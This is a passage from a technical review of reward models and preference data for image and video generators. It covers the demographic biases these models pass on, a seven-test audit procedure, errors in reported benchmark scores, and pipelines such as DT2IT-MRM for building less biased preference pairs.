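They first compared two public video models with versions that other developers had trained with reward models. ModelScope scored 0.48, and InstructVideo, its version trained with HPSv2.0, scored 0.53. VideoCrafter-2 scored 0.76, and T2V-Turbo-V1, its version trained with HPSv2.1 and two other reward models, scored 0.83. The share of videos showing men rose from 74% to 76% in the first pair and from 88% to 92% in the second, so most of the imbalance existed before reward training. Only the second rise is statistically significant (p = 0.009, against p = 0.11 for the first).

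The ethnicity results look mixed. Cai and colleagues measured over-representation as a group's share of the videos minus the share it would have if all groups appeared equally often. Over-representation of White people rose from 0.769 to 0.783 in the first pair and fell from 0.691 to 0.638 in the second.

The fall is probably an artefact of the calculation. With seven groups, an equal share is 1/7, so no group could score below −0.143, yet several do. The published scores add up only if the equal share was 1/5 for VideoCrafter-2 and 1/4 for T2V-Turbo-V1, which would happen if the calculation left out groups that never appeared. If so, White people appeared in 374 of 420 videos before reward training and 373 after it. The other groups changed more, with East Asian people falling from 21 videos to 3 and Middle Eastern people rising from 19 to 43. In the first pair, where the equal share was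 1/5 both times, White people rose from 407 videos to 413, which is not a significant change.

Public models differ in more than their reward model, so Cai and colleagues also trained one base model, a faster version of VideoCrafter-2, separately with each reward model. The last column of the table below uses the recalculated shares.

| Reward model used in training | Men's score minus women's on matched images | Gender score of the video model | Videos showing men | Videos showing White people |
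|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.80 | 90% | 89% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 0.91 | 96% | 87% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 0.23 | 61% | 93% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 0.37 | 69% | 88% |

Each reward model moved the policy in the direction of its own gender preference, but larger preferences did not produce larger effects. HPSv2.0 had by far the largest preference and the smallest effect, partly because a base model that already shows men 90% of the time can't show many more. HPSv2.1 had almost no preference on the matched images and the largest effect. Optimisation can enlarge a small gap in scores, but HPSv2.1 may also reward some other feature that is more common in pictures of women.

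The two experiments also gave opposite results for HPSv2.1. Used alone, it cut the share of men from 90% to 61%, but T2V-Turbo-V1, which was trained with HPSv2.1 and two other reward models, shows more men than its base model. The extra reward models or other differences in training could explain this. Either way, the bias of one reward model was not enough to predict the bias of the finished system.

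### Reversing the labels

Cai and colleagues then deliberately altered the reward data. They paired each FLUX picture of a man with pictures of women of the same ethnic group doing the same activity, which gave 2.94 million pairs. They made two datasets, one that always marked the man's picture as the chosen image and one that always marked the woman's. Both also included about 538,000 HPDv2 pairs of images without faces.

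The reward model trained on the first dataset scored men 1.53 standard deviations higher than women, while the one trained on the second scored women 0.74 standard deviations higher than men. Training a base video model with the first reward model raised its gender score from 0.80 to 0.96 and the share of its videos showing men from 90% to 98%. Training the same base model with the second reward model lowered the gender score to 0.31 and the share to 65%.

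This is the study's best evidence that preference data can change who appears in a policy's output. The two datasets contain the same pictures and differ only in the labels on the man–woman pairs, so the images can't explain the gap between 98% and 65%.

It is also an extreme test, since no real dataset has the same preference in every such pair. Even then, the policy trained to favour women showed men in about two thirds of its videos. Training lasted only 200 steps and included the ordinary video-generation loss, which may have limited the change.

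Cai and colleagues suggest that developers could find a balanced policy by adjusting the mixture of pairs, but they trained only on the two extremes. They decided against a neutral reward model because they expected it to reinforce the base model's preference for men. However, the formula for the optimal policy given earlier suggests that a reward unrelated to gender would leave the existing imbalance unchanged.

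### Optimising single images

Abdel Magid and colleagues tested what reward models push an image towards without training a policy. An image generator $G$ turns random noise $\varepsilon$ and a prompt $p$ into a picture. They kept the generator's weights fixed and adjusted the noise over 100 steps to raise the reward $R$:

$$\varepsilon^* = \arg\max_{\varepsilon} R\big(G(\varepsilon, p),\, p\big)$$

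A small extra term discourages unusual noise. The experiments used three generators and several reward models, including PickScore, HPS and ImageReward, which is also trained on human rankings.

One set of prompts described full-body photographs of men or women in ordinary situations, such as riding a bike or holding a book. An automated classifier flagged any picture with even mildly sexual content. Optimising for PickScore raised the flagged share by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Exposed skin, measured as a share of the visible person, rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. The researchers acknowledge that the classifier may flag women's bodies more readily, but the skin measure doesn't depend on the classifier.

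This effect could come from Pick-a-Pic. An earlier audit, *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (2024), examined ten random samples of 1,000 examples and found pornography, child sexual abuse material and sexualised images of women, some from prompts as plain as "An asian woman". Kirstain and colleagues had filtered prompts by keyword but warned that some explicit content remained. As with ethnicity, though, the presence of such images doesn't show that users preferred them to the alternatives.

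The test for race needed pictures of people from a known group, generated from prompts that didn't mention the group. Abdel Magid and colleagues searched for noise that would make a generator draw, say, a Black woman when asked only for "a photo of a doctor". They then optimised that noise for each reward model and classified the person in the resulting picture again by comparing it with photographs of people who had reported their own race and gender.

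| Reward model | Pictures of non-White people that became pictures of White people |
|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP | 36.2% |

With HPS and ImageReward, more than 80% of the pictures of Black people changed in this way, while pictures of White people almost always stayed the same. With ImageReward, more than 39% of the pictures of women also became pictures of men.

Part of this shift could come from the generators. They rarely draw a Black woman when asked for a doctor, so almost any change to the carefully chosen noise might bring back their usual output. The researchers also ran the optimisation in reverse, to lower the reward. Non-White people in the pictures then kept their race more often, so the reward models must be responsible for some of the shift, though how much is unclear. The optimisation settings also differed between reward models, which makes the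 three percentages hard to compare. And CLIP isn't trained on preference pairs, so its 36.2% can't come from biased preference data.

Abdel Magid and colleagues also scored sets of existing pictures that differ mainly in race and gender. HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest on average, even when the prompt described a "dishonest" person. This conflicts with Cai and colleagues' matched-image test, where White people did not score highest under either version of HPS. The two tests used different pictures and prompts, so a reward model's ethnic preference may depend on what the person is doing or how the picture looks.

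The reward models' gender preferences depended strongly on occupation. The models tended to give higher scores to the gender that holds most of the jobs in an occupation in the United States. However, men also scored higher for a substantial number of jobs with a female majority, while women did not score higher for jobs with a male majority.

### A preference for attractive faces

HPSv2.1 and PickScore might lead to more images of women because they reward attractive faces. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces and told them that all the faces were AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, participants tended to give higher ranks to faces they found more attractive, even when asked to judge only image quality. The effect was stronger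 when they were asked for their aesthetic preference. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so the ranking may have influenced the ratings.

Pick-a-Pic asked people which image they personally preferred, and HPD's instructions included personal aesthetic appeal. ImageReward's annotators had to judge fit with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness. Mannering and colleagues edited one facial attribute at a time in 100 photographs and measured how the scores changed. The correlation between an edit's effect on attractiveness and its effect on the score was 0.68 for HPSv2.1 and 0.64 for PickScore, but only 0.30 for ImageReward. The edits may have changed other features too. On unedited photographs, attractiveness had a correlation of 0.35 with the score from HPSv3, a newer model.

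When the researchers optimised the noise used to generate 300 faces to raise their HPSv2.1 scores, 61 faces changed from men to women and 3 from women to men. Most faces stayed in the same age group, but nearly all those that changed looked younger. In a larger run, the average attractiveness of one generator's faces rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the prompt asked for "a photo of an unattractive face".

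A reward for young, attractive faces could therefore increase the number of women even if annotators had no preference for women as such. That would help explain why HPSv2.1 changed the video model so much despite its small gender preference on matched images. It doesn't explain why HPSv2.0 moved the same video model towards men.

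## How to audit preference data and reward models

An audit can examine the preference pairs, a reward model trained on them, or both. The seven tests below begin with simple counts and end with human relabelling. Each misses faults that another can find, so passing one test isn't enough.

### Count length, author and format by label

For each pair, an auditor can record which answer is longer, who wrote each one, and which has features such as bullet points. The auditor can then check how often a simple rule, such as "pick the longer answer", selects the preferred one. If the feature is unrelated to the label, the rule will be right about half the time. On 1,000 pairs, chance alone would rarely move the result more than 3 points from 50%, so a result of 60% is a warning that the feature and the label may be related.

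Totals for a whole dataset can hide a cue that predicts which answer was chosen. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li and colleagues give a numerical example in which chosen and rejected answers are long equally often, yet length still predicts the label. This would happen if 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected answers were long for requests to describe a scene, and the reverse held for an equal number of counting questions. A reward model that recognised the type of question could then get 80% of randomly matched pairs right from length alone, counting ties as half. Auditors should therefore compare chosen and rejected answers separately for each type of question.

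Counting finds only the cues that someone thought to count. It also can't show whether the longer answers are really better.

### Train a reward model without the images

The next step is to train a text-only reward model from the same starting weights as the multimodal one and test both on held-out pairs with new images. If the two accuracies are within a few percentage points, as they were for VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V, the text alone is enough to predict most of the labels.

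That alone does not prove a defect, because some bad answers are bad on their wording. An answer may contradict itself, get a sum wrong or ignore the question, and a good reward model should give it a low score with or without the image. Suppose the text settles a share $v$ of the pairs and the text-only model guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is then

$$a = v + \frac{1-v}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v = 2a - 1$$

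If 40% of rejected answers had a plain fault in the wording, a text-only model that spotted those faults and guessed on the rest would be 70% accurate without any misleading cue. By the same calculation, such faults would have to appear in 71% of VLFeedback's rejected answers to fully explain the text-only model's 85.4% accuracy, and in 99% of POVID's to explain its accuracy there.

Auditors can find out how much of that is legitimate by showing people a sample of pairs without the images and asking them to name the fault in the worse answer. If people can do so in only 30% of pairs and the formula gives 71%, the model is probably using something else. Some of the difference may still come from background knowledge, such as where toasters usually stand.

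A dataset can still be biased if a text-only model predicts its preference labels poorly. The labels could depend on a combination of wording and some irrelevant feature of the image, which that model would miss.

### Test on other datasets

A text cue that works only in one dataset should fail on another, so an auditor can test for such cues by running both reward models on pairs that other people built in a different way. If accuracy drops sharply for both, the models may have relied on a cue of this kind. Shortcut-Failure Degradation, described earlier, measures whether they fail on the same pairs. But accuracy also drops when the two sets of annotators valued different things, and it stays high when both datasets share a cue.

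The test data must also be new to the model. Li and colleagues compared compact fingerprints of the training and benchmark images and found that 326 of VL-RewardBench's 1,247 pairs overlap with RLAIF-V. A 2-billion-parameter reward model fine-tuned on RLAIF-V scored 73.5% on the full benchmark, compared with 70.9% for one trained on edited captions. On the 921 pairs without overlap, the RLAIF-V model scored lower than the other, at 72.7% compared with 74.7%.

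### Swap the images

The fourth test replaces the image in each pair with one from another pair. If the reward model's accuracy hardly changes, it didn't need the correct image for most of the pairs it got right. Swapping the image has an advantage over removing it because the model still receives the kind of input it was trained on.

The results are hard to interpret. As with the image reliance score for AI judges, a small drop doesn't prove that the model ignores the image, and a large drop may mean only that the model can tell a kitchen from a street. There is also little to compare the results with. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li and colleagues removed images from their reward models' inputs but did not swap them, and the swapped-image results described earlier come from prompted judges.

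A more demanding version uses a similar photograph that makes the rejected answer correct. For the clock example, the new photograph would show a street clock at four o'clock. As with the symmetric training pairs described earlier, a reward model that relies only on wording prefers the same answer for both photographs, so it gets exactly one right.

### Change one fact

The auditor makes one detail of a correct answer false, such as by changing "11:20" to "10:20", and checks that the reward model scores the original higher. The test also needs harmless edits, such as changing "about 11:20" to "roughly 11:20", because otherwise a model that penalises any edited text would pass.

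*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* shows why an audit needs both edits that add errors and edits that keep the caption true. When Li and colleagues planted single errors in captions, every scorer they tested ranked the original above the altered copy at least 93% of the time. One scorer was an untrained judge that measures the probability a model assigns to the caption. It also scored the original higher 91% of the time after edits that kept the caption true, so its success on planted errors may have little to do with the image. On those same edits, the 2-billion-parameter reward model scored the original higher 51% of the time, close to the ideal of 50%. The 8-billion-parameter model did so only 29% of the time, so it usually favoured the edited version.

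A reward model that passes this test may still be poor at ranking natural answers, which differ in many ways at once. The same reward models could spot a planted error but were poor at finding the most truthful of 16 real captions.

### Let several reward models vote

Voting looks for wrong labels. For *DT2IT-MRM*, Zhang and colleagues had several reward models estimate how strongly each pair favours its chosen answer, then sorted the pairs by the result. A simple way to do this is to average the score gaps of $K$ reward models, after putting their scores on a common scale:

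$$\hat\delta = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[r_k(x,y_c) - r_k(x,y_r)\big]$$

A negative $\hat\delta$ means that the models on the whole favour the rejected answer, so the label is doubtful. (Zhang and colleagues also use the votes to clean their data, which the next section covers.)

Labels flagged as wrong are often correct. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong and five reward models, each right 80% of the time, make independent mistakes. A majority vote would flag about 94 of the wrong labels but also about 52 of the correct ones.

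Reward models make correlated mistakes because many were trained on the same public datasets. If they all favour fuller answers, they will agree with a wrong label that favours the fuller answer. Models trained on the audited pairs are even less reliable voters, since they may have memorised the labels.

### Relabel a sample by hand

People can check what the other tests only suggest, but how often they agree depends partly on their instructions. For the benchmark *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) had three annotators judge each answer. In pilot rounds, all three agreed on whether an answer was correct only 61% of the time. With new instructions to look for major errors and omissions and ignore debatable points, all three agreed 75% of the time.

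Experts also find faults that an automatic check would miss. Yasunaga and colleagues collected worked solutions to mathematics and college-level questions, all with correct final answers, then paid specialists $250 an hour to read the reasoning. They discarded 40% of the examples because the reasoning was flawed.

Auditors should relabel pairs without seeing the original labels. When their label differs from the original, they should record which answer was longer and who wrote it. A sample of 200 pairs is enough to estimate an error rate of 10% to within about 4 percentage points, but it has a 13% chance of containing no example of a fault that affects 1% of pairs. Human relabelling also can't expose a preference that the original and new annotators share.

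### What the reward benchmarks contain

Developers usually cite accuracy on public benchmarks as evidence that a reward model is good. These benchmarks are also preference datasets and have their own biases. The table lists the four main benchmarks and the highest scores in the sources used here, though newer models may have exceeded them.

| Benchmark | Pairs | What the pairs cover | Highest accuracy |
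|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench (November 2024) | 1,250, of which later work uses 1,247 | Hallucination (749), reasoning (318), general questions (183) | 83.5%, DT2IT-MRM (April 2026) |
| Multimodal RewardBench (February 2025) | 5,211, of which 4,711 are public | Correctness, preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety, short questions about images | 79.3%, DT2IT-MRM (April 2026) |
| MM-RLHF-RewardBench (2025) | 170 | Multiple choice, long and short answers, safety, video | 91.8%, BaseReward (2025) |
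| Multimodal RewardBench 2 (December 2025) | 4,000 | Image generation, image editing, mixed text and images, reasoning | 64.6%, Qwen3-VL-32B as a judge (October 2026) |

*VL-RewardBench* deliberately uses hard pairs. For the general and hallucination questions, Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) kept the 3,785 pairs that four small models all misjudged, then checked them by hand and discarded three quarters. On randomly chosen pairs of the same types, Gemini models scored above 95%. Such selection explains how a model can score well below 50%, as Qwen2-VL-7B did with 28.3%. It could also favour reward models with the opposite bias to the small models. If the small models tended to pick the fuller answer, a reward model that penalises detail would do well on the pairs they got wrong.

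Some of the pairs also come from POVID, RLAIF-V, RLHF-V, VLFeedback and WildVision, which are all common training sets. Li, Wei and colleagues found that the length differences between chosen and rejected answers were centred on zero. But as the first test showed, an overall balance can hide opposite cues in different types of question.

In Multimodal RewardBench, the same model wrote both answers to each knowledge or mathematics question, so a reward model can't use authorship to identify the chosen answer. It can in the LaTeX coding questions, where the chosen answer is always the reference code and the rejected one always comes from a model. In the 508 questions about social bias, such as whether a person in a photograph is rich or poor, the chosen answer is always "unclear".

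That one part can change the ranking. Because of it, the 2-billion-parameter reward model described earlier, which tended to favour short answers, scored higher overall than the 8-billion-parameter one, which tended to favour long answers (70.8% versus 65.9%). On the five categories that Li and colleagues consider more informative, the smaller model scored lower (60.2% versus 65.8%).

MM-RLHF-RewardBench is so small that BaseReward leads DT2IT-MRM, which scores 89.4%, by four pairs. Multimodal RewardBench 2 mostly tests judgements of generated images, and only 350 of its pairs have text-only answers.

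### Errors in the reported scores

Some published scores are wrong because of how researchers ran the benchmark. In *DT2IT-MRM*, Zhang and colleagues examined the evaluation of R1-Reward, a 7-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before picking the first or second answer. The preferred answer always came first, so a model that always replied "1" would have scored 100%. If a model picks the first answer on 20% of pairs regardless of content and is right on 70% of the others, this mistake raises its accuracy to 76%, from the 66% it would get if the preferred answer came first in half the pairs.

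*BaseReward* lists R1-Reward at 82.2% on Multimodal RewardBench and 71.4% on VL-RewardBench, averaged over categories. When Zhang and colleagues reran the model, the same averages were 52.1% and 46.6%. R1-Reward often got stuck repeating itself, so the program could not extract a verdict, and its 27.5% on coding suggests that missing verdicts counted as errors. The model may therefore judge better than the new scores imply. Those scores still help explain why R1-Reward trained a worse policy than BaseReward despite a higher reported score.

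Zhang and colleagues also found that BaseReward's category scores on VL-RewardBench don't match its overall score. The reported category scores are 68.6% for general questions, 92.2% for hallucination and 81.8% for reasoning. Their average, weighted by the number of pairs, is 86.1%, but the reported overall score is 82.2%. If the category scores are right, BaseReward has the highest score in the table, not DT2IT-MRM. Outsiders can't check because BaseReward's developers have not released the model.

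Even without mistakes, the choice of average can change which reward model ranks higher. Hallucination examples make up 60% of VL-RewardBench, so they dominate overall accuracy. Skywork-VL Reward scores higher than IXC-2.5-Reward on overall accuracy (73.1% to 65.8%) but lower when the three categories count equally (69.0% to 70.0%).

### Whether a higher score means better selection

Li, Wei and colleagues tested whether a judge's accuracy on VL-RewardBench predicts how useful it is for choosing between answers. Two 7-billion-parameter models each wrote eight answers to every question in MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions with images, and six AI judges picked the best of each eight. Judges with higher VL-RewardBench accuracy tended to improve the models' results more, with a correlation of 0.946 for one model and 0.914 for the other. When GPT-4o was the judge, LLaVA-OneVision-7B's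 accuracy rose from 35.7% to 52.5%.

Those correlations are imprecise because they are based on only six judges. By a standard approximation, their 95% confidence intervals are 0.58 to 0.99 and 0.40 to 0.99. Some of the benchmark's questions also came from MMMU-Pro.

Li and colleagues reached a different conclusion in October 2026. They ranked altered captions by how much the edit reduced CLIP's measure of how well the caption fits the image. They then trained one small reward model on the quarter with the largest drops and another on the quarter with the smallest. The two nearly tied on the five Multimodal RewardBench categories, at 59.7% and 60.3%. On the hallucination part of VL-RewardBench, they scored 72.0% and 78.4%, a difference of 6.4 points. (CLIP reads only the start of a long caption, so the two groups also differ in where the edits fall.)

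Benchmark rank did not predict best-of-16 results either. On 500 hard questions answered by an 8-billion-parameter policy, the smaller of the two main reward models picked a correct answer 77.6% of the time and the larger one 74.0%, although the larger one scored higher on VL-RewardBench and on the five categories. In another experiment, a reward model retrained on the policy's own correct and incorrect answers scored 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, against 67.9% for the model it replaced. But the captions it chose mentioned absent objects less often than the policy's default captions did, by 5.1 percentage points, an improvement the earlier model did not achieve. Some of the retrained model's training labels came from the same measure of absent objects, so this result is not evidence that it is more accurate in general.

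Both findings can hold, partly because the studies compared different ranges of models. The 16 judges in the original VL-RewardBench results scored from 34% to 62%, and a judge such as GPT-4o can solve many of the questions itself, which helps it both on the benchmark and in best-of-N. The two main reward models in the later study were only 1.3 points apart on VL-RewardBench. Suppose usefulness equals benchmark accuracy plus unrelated variation with a standard deviation of 3 points. The correlation between accuracy and usefulness would then be 0.96 among judges whose accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, but only 0.32 if that standard deviation were 1 point.

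In a benchmark pair, one answer usually has a clear error, whereas best-of-N requires finding the best of many similar answers from one policy. The gain from selecting answers with a reward model also depends on that policy. On MathVista and MMMU, taking the policy's most common answer beat the reward model by 1.4 to 3.8 points. On the hard questions, where the most common answer was wrong about a third of the time, the reward models beat it by 7 to 11 points.

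A benchmark can therefore separate strong judges from weak ones, but it is a poor guide for choosing between similar reward models. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, likewise warn that accuracy on pairs may not match results in best-of-N or reinforcement learning. A more direct test is to sample answers from the policy in question and compare the reward model's picks with random picks and, where answers can match exactly, with the most common answer.

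### A worked audit

The following dataset and all its results are invented. It has 1,000 pairs. The task is to describe a photograph in 600 of them and to read or count something in the other 400. Models A and B each wrote one answer per pair, and an AI judge chose the better one.

| Test | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Chosen answer is longer | 51% overall; 65% for descriptions, 30% for reading and counting |
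| Chosen answer is from model A | 72% |
| Held-out accuracy with and without images | 84% and 79% |
| Accuracy on another dataset, with and without images | 61% and 52% |
| Accuracy with swapped images | 78% |
| Original scores higher than an edited copy | 58% after a false edit, 56% after a harmless one |
| Five outside reward models vote | Majority favours the rejected answer in 180 pairs |
| People relabel 100 flagged and 100 other pairs | They reverse 45 flagged labels and 6 others |

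A rule that picks the longer description and the shorter answer to other questions would be right 67% of the time, a bias that the overall length figure doesn't show. Text-only accuracy of 79% implies that the wording is enough to predict the label in about 58% of the pairs. When people read 100 pairs without the images, they could name a real fault in only 30, so something else in the text probably reveals the label in many of the others. The text-only model's near-chance accuracy on the other dataset supports this.

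The edits are the clearest evidence against the reward model. It scores the original above a harmlessly edited version almost as often as above one with a false detail, so it barely detects wrong details. The drop from 84% to 78% with swapped images suggests that it uses the photographs a little, perhaps to check the general topic.

Based on the relabelled sample, about 81 of the 180 flagged pairs and 49 of the other 820 have wrong labels. The total is about 130, or 13%, with a 95% interval of roughly 90 to 170 pairs. Reversing every flagged label would correct about 81 labels but make about 99 correct ones wrong, so the auditors should use the votes only as a list of pairs to check. At 65 seconds per judgement, the average for VL-RewardBench, having three people judge each of the 200 pairs would take about 11 hours in total.

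The judge had favoured model A in 36 of the 45 flagged labels that people reversed. If the other errors follow the same pattern, A's true win rate is about 64%, not 72%. Part of the authorship cue therefore comes from the judge's bias, which relabelling can remove. The rest reflects a real difference in quality between the two models and would remain even if every label were correct.

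## Building preference data with fewer misleading cues

When one model actually writes better answers than another, correcting the labels can't remove the authorship cue. Developers have to change where the answers come from. They can take both answers from one model, change a single fact in a good answer, or collect the policy's own right and wrong answers.

### Taking both answers from one model

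Suppose GPT-4o starts 60% of its answers with "The image shows" and LLaVA-OV starts 10% of its answers that way. Suppose also that GPT-4o's answer is chosen in 70% of their pairs and that the phrase does not affect the choice. The phrase then opens 45% of chosen answers and 25% of rejected ones. By the ratio result given earlier, an ideal reward model would add $\log(0.45/0.25) \approx 0.59$ to the score of any answer that starts this way. If GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, the phrase would be equally common in chosen and rejected answers, and the reward model would add nothing for it.

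Yu and colleagues call this deconfounded sampling in *RLAIF-V* (2024). They tested it by training LLaVA-1.5-7B with DPO on three sets of preference pairs, all using questions from RLHF-V.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Object HalBench descriptions with an absent object | AMBER accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human correction | The flawed answer that people corrected | 28.5% | 76.4% |
| Same model as the rejected answer | Same model as the chosen answer | 10.1% | 80.1% |
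| Human correction | Model answer, as in the row above | 25.7% | 73.3% |

Restoring the human corrections as the chosen answers removed most of the benefit, even though the corrections were better answers. Yu and colleagues suspect that the corrections introduced shallow patterns. But the swap also made the chosen answers unlike anything LLaVA would write, so DPO trained the policy on answers it rarely produces. One could isolate the style cue by comparing pairs written by one outside model with pairs written by two.

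Sampling both answers from the same model doesn't remove length cues. RLAIF-V labels the answer with fewer rejected claims as preferred, and an answer that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. If one claim in ten is false, an answer with ten claims contains one error on average and an answer with four contains 0.4. Yu and colleagues therefore dropped pairs with very short preferred answers until the average length difference was less than one word.

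That average is small because larger gaps in opposite directions cancel out almost exactly. *VAPR* (Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2025) found that the chosen answer in RLAIF-V is longer in 45% of pairs, by 17 tokens on average, and shorter in the other 55%, by 14 tokens. The two answers in a pair therefore differ by 15 tokens on average, and length could still predict the label within particular types of question.

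### The DT2IT-MRM pipeline

*DT2IT-MRM* (April 2026) combines same-model sampling with a judge that has the known answer. Zhang and colleagues build their pairs in five steps:

1. They collect questions with reference answers from existing training sets. The questions cover photographs, charts, documents, science, mathematics and safety.
2. For each question, they draw one model at random from a pool of six and have it write several answers. The pool contains GPT-5-chat, GPT-4o-mini, and two sizes each of Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5.
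3. GPT-5.2 receives the reference answer and all the candidates together. It writes its own answer first, in case the reference is wrong, and then scores each candidate from 0 to 10 on six criteria.
4. If every candidate scores badly, a randomly drawn proprietary model writes a better answer with the reference in view. If every candidate scores well, the original model answers again from a noisy copy of the image.
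5. GPT-5.2 scores each answer again in a separate prompt. A pair enters the dataset only if the same answer wins both times.

The judge also sets the weight of each criterion for each question. The overall score is

$$S = \sum_{m=1}^{6} w_m s_m, \qquad \sum_{m=1}^{6} w_m = 1$$

where $s_m$ is the score on criterion $m$ and $w_m$ is its weight. This can fix a problem described earlier with VLFeedback's plain average, under which a detailed but partly wrong answer with ratings of 5, 3 and 5 for helpfulness, faithfulness and ethics beat an accurate one with 3, 5 and 4. If faithfulness has a weight of 0.6 and the other two have 0.2 each, the accurate answer wins by 4.4 to 3.8.

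Step 4 brings back some of the authorship cue, because the added stronger answers come from a different model and will usually be the chosen ones. Using several proprietary models makes the cue less specific, but they may still share a style. The added weaker answers avoid this cue, though those based on a noisy image may be vaguer than usual. This step increased the dataset from 355,000 to 405,000 pairs, so it affected about one pair in eight at that point.

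The next table shows the reward model's accuracy after training on the output of each version of the pipeline. Combined accuracy counts every benchmark pair equally.

| Version | Pairs | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint scoring only | 355,000 | 74.7% | 76.4% | 77.1% | 76.1% |
| With added stronger and weaker answers | 405,000 | 75.6% | 77.2% | 79.4% | 76.9% |
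| With agreement between joint and separate scores | 337,000 | 77.7% | 78.8% | 81.2% | 78.7% |

The agreement rule discarded 17% of the pairs and produced the largest gain, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to removing position bias. Two scores from the same judge will also disagree most often when the answers are close in quality, so the rule probably removed many close pairs too. That works against the pipeline's aim of including both strong and weak preferences.

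All three versions take the original candidates from one model per question. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much same-model sampling contributes.

### Comparing datasets of equal size

Zhang and colleagues also compared their data with four public datasets. They randomly sampled their own pairs to match the size of three of the datasets, and cut the fourth, MMPR, to the size of their full set. They then trained a reward model on each set.

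| Training data | Pairs | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-RLHF | 50,000 | 51.2% | 75.7% | 94.7% | 71.2% |
| New data | 50,000 | 75.9% | 78.0% | 77.1% | 77.5% |
| RLAIF-V | 83,000 | 77.9% | 71.9% | 72.4% | 73.2% |
| New data | 83,000 | 76.3% | 79.1% | 76.5% | 78.5% |
| VLFeedback | 317,000 | 63.4% | 74.9% | 81.8% | 72.7% |
| New data | 317,000 | 77.9% | 79.1% | 80.6% | 78.9% |
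| MMPR | 337,000 | 70.9% | 64.4% | 73.5% | 65.9% |
| New data | 337,000 | 77.7% | 78.8% | 81.2% | 78.7% |

Unlike MM-RLHF, the new data gave similar results on all three benchmarks. Increasing the dataset from 50,000 pairs to 337,000 raised combined accuracy by only 1.2 points.

The public datasets offer an indirect test of whether same-model sampling improves transfer. RLAIF-V and most of MMPR pair answers from one model, while MM-RLHF and VLFeedback mix models. If authorship were the main reason for poor transfer, reward models trained on RLAIF-V and MMPR should do better on outside benchmarks than those trained on the two mixed datasets. They do better on VL-RewardBench but worse on Multimodal RewardBench.

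Subject matter may explain both results. RLAIF-V targets hallucination, which accounts for 60% of VL-RewardBench, and the dataset and benchmark overlap. MMPR consists mostly of worked solutions to problems. A newer judge with access to reference answers also labeled the new data, so better labels could account for much of the data's advantage. One could separate these explanations by having GPT-5.2 label answers from a mix of models in the same way.

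### Pairs whose wording can't predict the label

Another 133,000 pairs in DT2IT-MRM come from human rankings of generated images. The reward model receives the prompt and both images, and the two "answers" are sentences such as "Image 1 is better than Image 2" and the reverse. Zhang and colleagues shuffle the order of the images so that each sentence is chosen about half the time. Wording alone therefore can't predict the label, as with the symmetric pairs described earlier for DPO.

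A reward model trained on 50,000 of these pairs reached 63.1% combined accuracy. With the format from *Omni-Reward*, which scores the prompt as if it were an answer about one image at a time, it reached 53.0%. Both sides share the same prompt in that format, so text can't predict the label there either. The gain must come from something else, perhaps from seeing the images together. Adding all 133,000 pairs to the main set raised combined accuracy from 78.7% to 79.4%. Some of the rankings come from HPDv2, and any demographic preferences in them carry over.

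### Best-of-4 and DPO results

The final reward model was trained on this data and cleaned public data. Zhang and colleagues tested it by having it pick the best of four answers. The scores below are for MM-Vet.

| Policy | No selection | IXC-2.5-Reward | Skywork-VL Reward | DT2IT-MRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 51.2 | 52.0 | 54.6 | 61.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 46.2 | 49.6 | 51.9 | 56.2 |
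| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.8 | 56.8 | 54.9 | 58.7 |

With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the strongest policy, both older reward models made the answers worse, and DT2IT-MRM improved them by only 0.9 points. DT2IT-MRM also gave the largest gains on two sets of everyday questions, LLaVA-in-the-Wild and LLaVA-Wilder.

DPO training on preference pairs built with DT2IT-MRM raised LLaVA-OneVision-7B's LLaVA-Wilder score from 60.9 to 73.3, compared with 64.4 using IXC-2.5-Reward and 63.1 using Skywork-VL Reward. On MMHal-Bench, a hallucination test, the three trained models' scores were much closer (3.18, 3.11 and 3.04, respectively, up from 2.93).

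AI judges usually grade these benchmarks, and they may share preferences with GPT-5.2. DT2IT-MRM also starts from Qwen3-VL-8B, which is newer than the base models of its competitors, so its data may not explain all of its advantage. A version built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the same base model as Skywork-VL Reward, scored 82.5% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 73.1% for Skywork. The data must explain some of that gap, but DT2IT-MRM also had almost five times as many pairs.

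### Changing one fact

In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li and colleagues use a simple program to turn each chosen answer into a rejected one. The chosen answers are captions that people wrote for web images, and the program replaces a word for a colour, number, size or position. For example, "two brown horses beside a red fence" becomes "two brown horses beside a blue fence". The author, length and style stay the same, and nobody has to label anything. The program builds 22,000 pairs in ten seconds on one processor core.

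With 15,000 pairs of this kind, a 2-billion-parameter reward model with one trained layer scored 70.9% on VL-RewardBench. The same number of RLAIF-V pairs gave 66.0%, but the captions contained more than twice as much text. The advantage shrank when Li and colleagues trained the whole language part of the model on RLAIF-V, as the previous section showed.

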